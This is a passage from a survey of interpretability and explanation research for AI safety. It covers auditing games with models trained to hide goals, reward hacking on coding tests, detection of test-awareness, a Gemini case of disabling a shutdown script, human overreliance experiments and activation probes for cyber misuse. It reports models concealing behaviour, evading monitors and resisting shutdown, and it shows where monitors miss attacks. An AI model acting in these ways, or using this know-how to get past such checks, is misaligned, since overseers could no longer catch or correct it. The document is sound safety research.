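Here *z* is a training example, *y* is the output being explained, and *η*<sub>*t*</sub> is the size of the training steps at copy *t*. *L*<sub>*t*</sub> measures how badly copy *t* predicts a text, and its gradient ∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub> shows how each parameter affects that error. If the gradients for *z* and *y* point in similar directions, a training step that made *z* more likely also made *y* more likely, and the influence is positive. A person then reads a list of training examples ranked by influence.

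Suppose an agent keeps deleting users' original files. Tests of its outputs would reveal the habit but not its source. If a search of the training data turned up a batch of demonstrations in which a tidy folder always contained a single file, the developer could remove them before training the next model. Barez and colleagues do not count this kind of search as interpretability in the strict sense, because it ignores what happens inside the network. Their survey still covers it because researchers increasingly combine it with interpretability. They use internal features to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it.

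### Auditing games

An auditing game is a planted-fault test in which teams of people investigate. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed against a model trained to hide something. But four teams are too few to show which tools led to success, and no team can repeat the game because its members then know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times.

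Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which was more thorough because it also penalised confessions.

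The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with many automatically written openings | 58.0% |
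| The model writes the user's next message, in many automatically written situations | 53.2% |
| The model must start its answers with given words, with many automatically written versions | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens made little difference on any kind of model. The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger protection.

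Internal methods sometimes helped. One document-trained model was sceptical about laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with each of two tools that need no access to internals. None of the internal methods helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. It found this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when the model wrote the user's messages. In those messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

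Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Tools that altered the models to be more honest also misled the agents, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agents had ten guesses each, so the results give little indication of how often an audit would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

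Other games have given mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, questioning and testing were not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their written descriptions of activations helped agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and that agents with these descriptions could succeed without seeing the model's training data. However, Barez and colleagues cite work in which activation oracles did not clearly help automatic investigators.

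Some of these differences may come from the way researchers plant the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training had also lowered the quality of their general conversation to 86% of the original model's, and some gave no answer when asked for an explanation, because they had learned to say only yes or no. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models recovered much of their ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, the success of the logit lens had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge.

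An interpretability method can fail a planted-fault test because planting the fault damaged the model, which makes a failure less informative. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may instead be too easy to audit. Wang and colleagues planted three biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and giving Asian patients low doses. Whether an automatic auditor found these biases depended on how well the training had preserved the rest of the model.

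### System cards and investigations

The best-known use of internal methods in a safety assessment is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Henry recounts, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. The researchers found directions in the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and suppressed them while the model ran. The model then voiced less suspicion and, with some of the directions, misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Under most settings the rate of misbehavior was between 0 and 5%. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

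The perfect score had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not conclude that the model was scheming. Even the worst result was no worse than the previous model's, which was about 11%. The finding still matters for deployment, where situations will not always look like tests.

In 2026, Anthropic used such methods more routinely. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automatic system that flagged training transcripts in which certain features were active at or above the 99th percentile. The system found episodes in which the model manipulated others, bypassed security or broke rules. In one, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing"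 was active on words such as "dishonest". The feature drew attention to a workaround that could have passed for routine file handling, though its label does not mean that the model felt guilty.

The same system card reports that representations of positive emotion reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. A list of deleted files would not reveal this possible cause of side effects. Anthropic also used a technique that can produce false output, and treated a concept as well supported only if it appeared consistently at several positions in the text.

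Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude on real systems and an incident during testing by UK AISI. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was computing when it acted and which features of the situation influenced it. The model's activations can provide evidence of this separate from its own account in the transcript.

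The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had no evidence from inside the network. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report did not contain them either. OpenAI said that by the time of the investigation, even its own researchers could not run the main model. Access to the activations might not have settled the question of motive, though. Henry quotes a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, conditions much like those of the incident.

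### Two laboratories change course

For years, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both pursued a complete account of how a neural network works. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal to work on problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team said that full reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach and that its useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. Rapid progress in AI had also made it possible to study worrying behaviour in real models instead of toy ones.

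The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the argument. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, and judged progress by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. In hindsight, the researchers could not say how good a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on actual tasks. They had expected probes built on autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but mostly they did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, and in the Sonnet 4.5 audit they did no better than simple steering directions.

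The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead. Such a dataset can supply the labels that a probe benefits from and an autoencoder does not use.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompts, probes and the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. After reading the chain of thought, the researchers suspected that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that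 shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. This result supports their explanation and required no analysis of the model's activations.

Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main priorities are detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, and wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

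The two teams have similar practical aims but draw on different experience. DeepMind solved the shutdown puzzle by reading the model's written reasoning. Anthropic is concerned that this method will work less often as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra do more of their reasoning without writing it out. If that trend continues, reading the reasoning, which is the simplest method, will fail in some of the most important cases, and internal methods will be needed even where they are clumsy.

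Some researchers still defend the old goal. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that important scientific discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. On this view, researchers who accept only projects likely to pay off within ten years will miss the breakthroughs. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Members of DeepMind's team disagree about how much weight to give basic science, but the team thinks part of the field should pursue it.

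A few good probes can show that a model has a fault, but ruling out faults would require a nearly complete account of the model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could still exist in the other 70%.

There are signs that such an account is closer than it seemed. Henry reports that Goodfire's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire says the numbers come from preliminary audits and that its one graph from a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked slice. Understanding most neurons individually also would not explain how they work together.

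Even a thorough analysis can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. In 2023, researchers published an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, others argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the task has an exact mathematical description.

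### Whether understanding makes a model safer

Many researchers assume that understanding how models work makes them safer. Barez and colleagues wrote their November 2026 survey to find out whether this is true, and in it they call the assumption "largely untested". The University of Oxford, where several of them work, summarised their position in its announcement of the survey, saying that understanding is not a solution to AI safety on its own but could provide tools for finding hidden behaviour, changing how models represent information and correcting what they have learned.

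The survey's recommendations are more modest than the field's early ambitions. For auditing a model before release, it suggests behavioural tests, probes and automatic auditing agents. For monitoring a model in use, it suggests autoencoders, circuits and probes, of which probes need the least compute. On AuditBench, simpler methods usually worked at least as well as internal ones, but the benchmark uses narrowly trained models and an investigator that made poor use of some of its evidence.

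Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence, where a developer releases a dangerous model because an analysis of part of it found nothing wrong. They therefore want every auditor to report how much of the model they examined and which tools they used. For example, a team could report that it found no circuit for deception among the top 10% of features and connections by attribution score, but could not conclude that the model contains no such circuit.

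## Whether people given an explanation notice the fault

A faithful explanation can help prevent harm only if its reader notices the fault, and regulators often assume that readers will. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on people to oversee high-risk systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a medical model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

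### Appropriate reliance and overreliance

People rely on an AI system appropriately if they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Rejecting correct outputs is underreliance, and accepting wrong ones is overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept.

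This standard can be harsh on a doctor who follows a model that is usually better than she is, because she will sometimes accept a wrong answer even though her strategy is sensible. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. The outcome matters more for preventing harm.

Explanations can improve people's decisions without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right. Explanations make her 15 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong:

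| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (overreliance) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions in total | 66 | 75 |

She makes nine more correct decisions but catches three fewer faults. If the model were used in a new region where only 40 of its 100 recommendations were right, the same extra trust would lower her correct decisions from 58 to 55. When trust rises equally for right and wrong outputs, the total improves whenever more than half of the outputs are right, so a gain in overall accuracy is poor evidence that explanations help people notice faults.

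Some studies cannot detect this problem. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice participants received was correct, so greater trust could only help them. Agreement with a model is also a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Campagner and colleagues (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found that up to 81% agreed with the AI, while appropriate reliance varied.

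### Clinicians and a biased X-ray model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model, in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist describes the procedure:

1. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.
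2. The first two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' normal accuracy, which was 73%.
3. The next six came with a model's ratings. Some ratings were from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.
4. A random 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, and the other 231 saw only the ratings.
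5. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and the fault was clearly visible in its heatmaps, which highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Change from the 73% baseline, in percentage points | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
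|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

If the clinicians had ignored the biased model, their accuracy would have stayed at about 73%. Instead it fell by 11.3 percentage points. The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was not working properly.

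This is strong evidence against relying on a busy clinician and a heatmap as the last safeguard. But the study was an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average, and each saw the AI's output for only six patients, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. It also scored diagnoses, so a clinician who found a heatmap strange but followed the rating anyway counted the same as one who noticed nothing. An auditor whose job was to judge the model, and who looked through hundreds of these heatmaps, might well have done better.

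### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Heatmaps are approximate and take some skill to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with a simple formula, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model with either two features or eight. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

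The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's prices. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

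In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't. With it, both groups corrected more of the error and did about equally well.

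A separate program could issue such warnings, but only for cases that look unusual. The biased X-ray model made its mistakes on patients over 80, who are not unusual in a hospital.

The formula did help the researchers, who chose the three-bathroom apartment because the formula showed that the model would overvalue it. They were looking for a weakness, understood linear models and had no prices to estimate. The same explanation helped them find a fault in the model beforehand but made it harder for others to notice the resulting error in a particular case. The doctors who spotted the asthma rule were in a similar position to the researchers.

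### The average effect

The best available summary of such experiments is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026) of 33 studies from 27 papers, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It covers feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example, on tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). Most of that gain came from the advice, since explanations added 0.09 standard deviations over advice alone (0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person with explanations would beat a random person with advice alone about 52.5% of the time.

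Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag measured accuracy, not overreliance, so some of the gain may have come from extra trust in models that were mostly right, as with the loan officer.

Results from specialists look similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant.

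*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The published version covers 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. Combinations did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI, presumably because those people could tell when to overrule it.

### When checking is cheap

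Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice. People compare the effort of checking an answer with the benefit of getting it right, and checking most explanations in earlier studies took about as much effort as doing the task. To test this, they ran five experiments in which 731 people tried to pick the correct one of a maze's four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

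In the first experiment, with 340 people, the path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on large ones. The estimated effect was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong answer nearly six times lower. The other experiments varied the effort and the reward:

- A path written out in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance, although it contained the same information.
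- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A rough formula shows why this matters for rare faults. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *q* the probability that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose *L* is $1,000, *q* is 0.9 and a check takes five minutes of work worth $5. If one output in five is wrong, as in the mazes, a check is worth $180. If one in 10,000 is wrong, as in the bank with the monitor, it is worth nine cents, and a sensible employee would stop checking. Among the cases that the monitor flags, about 0.9% are faulty, so a check is worth about $8 and pays again.

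Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced overreliance, but people also rejected correct answers more often. The participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Whether the explanation exposes the error

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, for example by quoting the passage of a trusted text that contains the answer, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. The other 24 mostly used feature attributions. The pair outperformed both the person and the AI in only three of these, and in those three they did just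 as well when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. The theory also offers little help with many important decisions, because no explanation lets people verify in advance whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay.

They even call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions about single cases. In the maze, a valid path proves the exit right even if the AI found it another way. But they limit the argument to such decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how it will behave elsewhere. Debugging and prediction are often more important for AI safety research than checking single decisions. A biased model can give the right diagnosis for an 85-year-old patient who does have pneumonia.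 Verifying that diagnosis would not reveal the bias, but a faithful heatmap could, if someone understood it.

Readers therefore need different expertise for different faults. The clinicians in Jabbour's study knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but they also had to know what a heatmap represents and infer from it that the model was unsound. The asthma rule was easier to check because it was a medical statement any doctor could compare with what they knew. Training in machine learning is not enough either, as Adebayo and colleagues' test with dog-breed models showed.

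Experimental tasks involving mazes and apartment prices are very different from decisions made in a hospital or a bank. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, concludes that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions. Safety researchers have done little to fill this gap, since 94% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted rely on automated metrics.

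### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap but also make wrong answers more persuasive. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. There is little reason to expect a language model's fluent explanations to be safer.

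A written explanation can also make an error easier to find. For example, a doctor can look up a cited laboratory value, and a programmer can run a suggested test. Four of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list used written reasons, and in two of those four, people could also ask the system questions. Research in medicine has only begun to separate these effects. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how the models' explanations influence physicians.

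A reason can pass every check and still hide the fault. In the loan experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, an officer who calculated the debt-to-income ratio would have found it correct and become more confident, even though the applicant's religion had changed the outcome.

### When the reader is another AI model

People may no longer need to read most explanations themselves. OpenAI's monitors read the chains of thought of other models, and the investigators on AuditBench were AI agents. The biggest change is in the cost of checking. If a model can perform the $5 check for one cent, the check is worth doing even when its benefit is only nine cents, and a bank could check every decision. An AI reader can also compare thousands of pairs of applications that differ in a single detail, which no loan officer would have time to do.

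Researchers can test an AI monitor far more thoroughly than they can test clinicians, because they can run thousands of trials with planted faults, both with and without the explanation. OpenAI's monitors caught more faults when they could read the chain of thought, which is clearer evidence that an explanation helps its reader catch faults than anything in the heatmap experiments.

But an AI reader can also overlook evidence it has been given. The AuditBench investigator overlooked the features about programming contests, and false confessions also misled it.

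Two models with similar training may also accept the same bad argument. A monitor that reads only the text about the debt-to-income ratio has no more evidence of religious bias than the loan officer had. And a model may write its reasoning to get past a monitor, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did when OpenAI told it to.

A person usually still has to decide what to do about an alarm, and may rely too much or too little on the monitor, as with the original model. If 99 of 100 alarms are false, reviewers may learn to dismiss them all, including the real one. If the monitor is nearly always right, they may stop checking its reports. A fair experiment would give people an AI reader's reports on models with planted faults, include some wrong reports, and count how many faults they catch.

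## Using an explanation to limit a side effect

After finding a fault, people still have to correct it or limit the harm it does. If an auditor learns that a loan model penalises applicants of one religion, the bank has to stop using the model, change it, or catch its bad decisions one by one. Developers can also limit some harms without explaining them. In the tests of office agents, for example, asking for confirmation prevented more than half of the unauthorised changes, whatever had caused them. An explanation helps with a repair if it points to a change that is easier to make or more precise than a general precaution like this.

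### Six responses to a fault

The possible responses differ in how much they depend on the explanation being right. The table starts with the least dependent.

| Response | What the explanation has to get right | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold or delay release | Something may be seriously wrong | People wait for a model that was sound |
| Correct the training data | Which examples cause the fault | Developers discard good examples and the fault remains |
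| Edit a readable model | Which term is wrong, and by how much | The model loses a real pattern |
| Penalise reliance on a named feature | Which part of the input should not matter | The model loses useful information or turns to another cue |
| Remove or steer an internal concept | What a pattern of activations represents | Other abilities suffer and the behaviour continues |
| Block outputs with a monitor | Each individual case | Harmful outputs get through and harmless ones do not |

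Withholding a model requires very little trust in an explanation. The pneumonia researchers had no explanation of their neural networks, and gave them up because of a rule that a different model had learned. A monitor requires the most trust, because it acts on thousands of cases that nobody reviews, and a mistake repeats until somebody notices.

### Penalising a wrong reason

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on a feature is to delete the feature from the input. A bank could strip out the sentence about religion before the model reads an application, although a name or a postcode may carry some of the same information. In an image, the people who mark the offending pixels may not mark them precisely. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, therefore leave the feature in place and penalise the model for using it:

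loss = prediction error + λ × sum over *n* and *d* of (*A*<sub>*nd*</sub> × ∂*s*<sub>*n*</sub>/∂*x*<sub>*nd*</sub>)² + penalty on large weights

Here *x*<sub>*nd*</sub> is feature *d* of training example *n*, and *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer. *A*<sub>*nd*</sub> is 1 if a person has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 if not. The gradient measures how much the model's answer would shift if the feature changed slightly, so the middle term grows when the model responds to a feature marked as irrelevant.

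In the X-ray example, the model's output rises as the hospital's mark fades in, at a rate of 0.40 on an image with a lesion and 0.50 on an image without one. A simplified penalty that uses the output itself would add λ × (0.40² + 0.50²) = 0.41λ to the loss for these two images, and nothing for a model that ignored the mark.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, and both LIME and the gradients showed that it was relying on the square. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on digits without squares.

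λ is hard to set by the usual method, which is to try several values on data held back from training. If those data contain the same cue, a model that still uses it will get the best score. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the prediction error and the new penalty are about the same size. If λ is much larger than that, training gives correct answers almost no weight, and the model does no better than random guessing.

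The method also requires somebody to name the cue, but this can take little work. In a small artificial task, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the dataset, was enough to make the model switch rules, as long as every training batch included some of the marked images.

When nobody knows the cue, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models. After each one, a program marks the features it relied on most, and the next model has to avoid them. A domain expert then chooses between models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. On the digits, one extra round restored normal accuracy without anyone identifying the square, though in some cases later models used the square again. An engineer can also compare saliency maps across the series.

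A gradient describes the model faithfully only close to one example. A network could fail to respond to slight changes in the square in every training image and still give a different answer when the shade changes a lot. The score on images with random shades is therefore much stronger evidence that the repair worked than a clean-looking gradient map would have been.

### Taking a concept out of the network

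People cannot mark the offending pixels when a language model has learned to give reckless advice, because the fault is spread over whole sentences. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, works on activations instead. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, and it can teach a model more than its developers wanted. The method works as follows:

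1. Find a direction **v** in the activations that represents the unwanted concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and have somebody judge what it means.
2. During fine-tuning, remove that direction from the activations **h** at every step: **h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**, where **v** has length 1.
3. After fine-tuning, stop removing it and use the network normally.

If **h** is (2, 1) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), then **h** · **v** is 2, and **h**′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along **v**. While the concept is missing, the training algorithm cannot reduce the model's mistakes by relying more on it, so it has to fit the examples some other way. The developers need the right direction but no examples of good behaviour. If the network also represents the concept in a second direction that they missed, training can use that direction instead.

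Steering changes a model's activations while it is in use, usually by adding a multiple of a chosen direction, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering as a way to repair a misaligned language model. Fine-tuning on risky financial data had raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, including on unrelated subjects. The researchers took a direction for honesty from the original model and used it to steer the fine-tuned one.

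| | Original model | After fine-tuning | Steered, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% and 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it had been before the damage, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained. A developer who thought the problem was a loss of honesty, and tested only honesty, would have concluded that steering had fixed the model.

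Changing a concept can also make things worse, as it did under some settings when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. Removing a concept completely is even riskier if the concept has legitimate uses. A loan model doesn't need to use the applicant's religion, but a language model without a usable concept of deception might be unable to warn someone about a scam.

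### Monitors that read activations

A monitor tries to stop harm case by case, without fixing the underlying fault in the model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes text monitors, in which a second language model reads the input and output, from activation monitors, which are probes that run while the model generates text. Text can mislead a monitor. Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent unwanted behaviour of Claude and other systems.

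Probes are also cheap to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with an equally capable language model could double the cost of running a system, whereas a probe reuses activations the system has already computed. Their work at Google DeepMind informed probes that now look for requests for help with cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The attacker wants the harm, but causing it is not part of Gemini's intended function.

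The main difficulty was length. A simple probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose that harmless tokens score −1, harmful ones score +10, and someone hides a 50-token request for an attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens:

average = (899,950 × −1 + 50 × 10) ÷ 900,000 ≈ −0.999

The request barely changes the result. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts helped, but made training 22 times as expensive. A cheaper solution was a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and outputs the highest average, which would be +10 in the example. Trained only on short prompts, this probe missed 3% of the attacks in long ones.

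Taking a maximum can cause false positives on long prompts, because they offer many chances for something harmless to score highly. One design that picked out the highest-scoring single tokens wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 1.2%. The next table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text monitor.

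| Request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless question about cybersecurity | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack in a long prompt | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack that develops over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack that another model has rewritten as a story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

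The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, but a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would still mean blocking 7,000 of every million ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the two monitors. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower weighted error total than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. The total counts flagging an ordinary request ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are so rare.

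These techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. That is a serious weakness against criminals, but it may matter less for accidental side effects, since an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy is not trying to evade the monitor. The long prompts are more relevant to accidents, because they showed that a probe can work well in testing and fail almost completely on kinds of input its developers left out.

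Kramár and colleagues checked only requests. A monitor that scores each new token can also intervene partway through an answer, by stopping it or steering the model towards a safe one. In *Undercurrent* (2026), Khatri describes software from his own company that does this in two ways. An inline probe pauses the model until it has a result, so it can stop a request before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but it may raise the alarm only after the damage is done. The operator also chooses whether the system carries on ("fails open") or stops ("fails closed") if an inline probe takes too long. Waiting and failing closed seem worth the delay for an agent about to delete files, because nobody can undo the deletion, but probably not for a chatbot recommending recipes.

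### When the explanation becomes the target

Penalising a model whenever its explanation appears to reveal bad behaviour is the most hazardous way to use an explanation. Training favours any change that lowers the penalty, and the model can lower it by changing what it writes while behaving as before.

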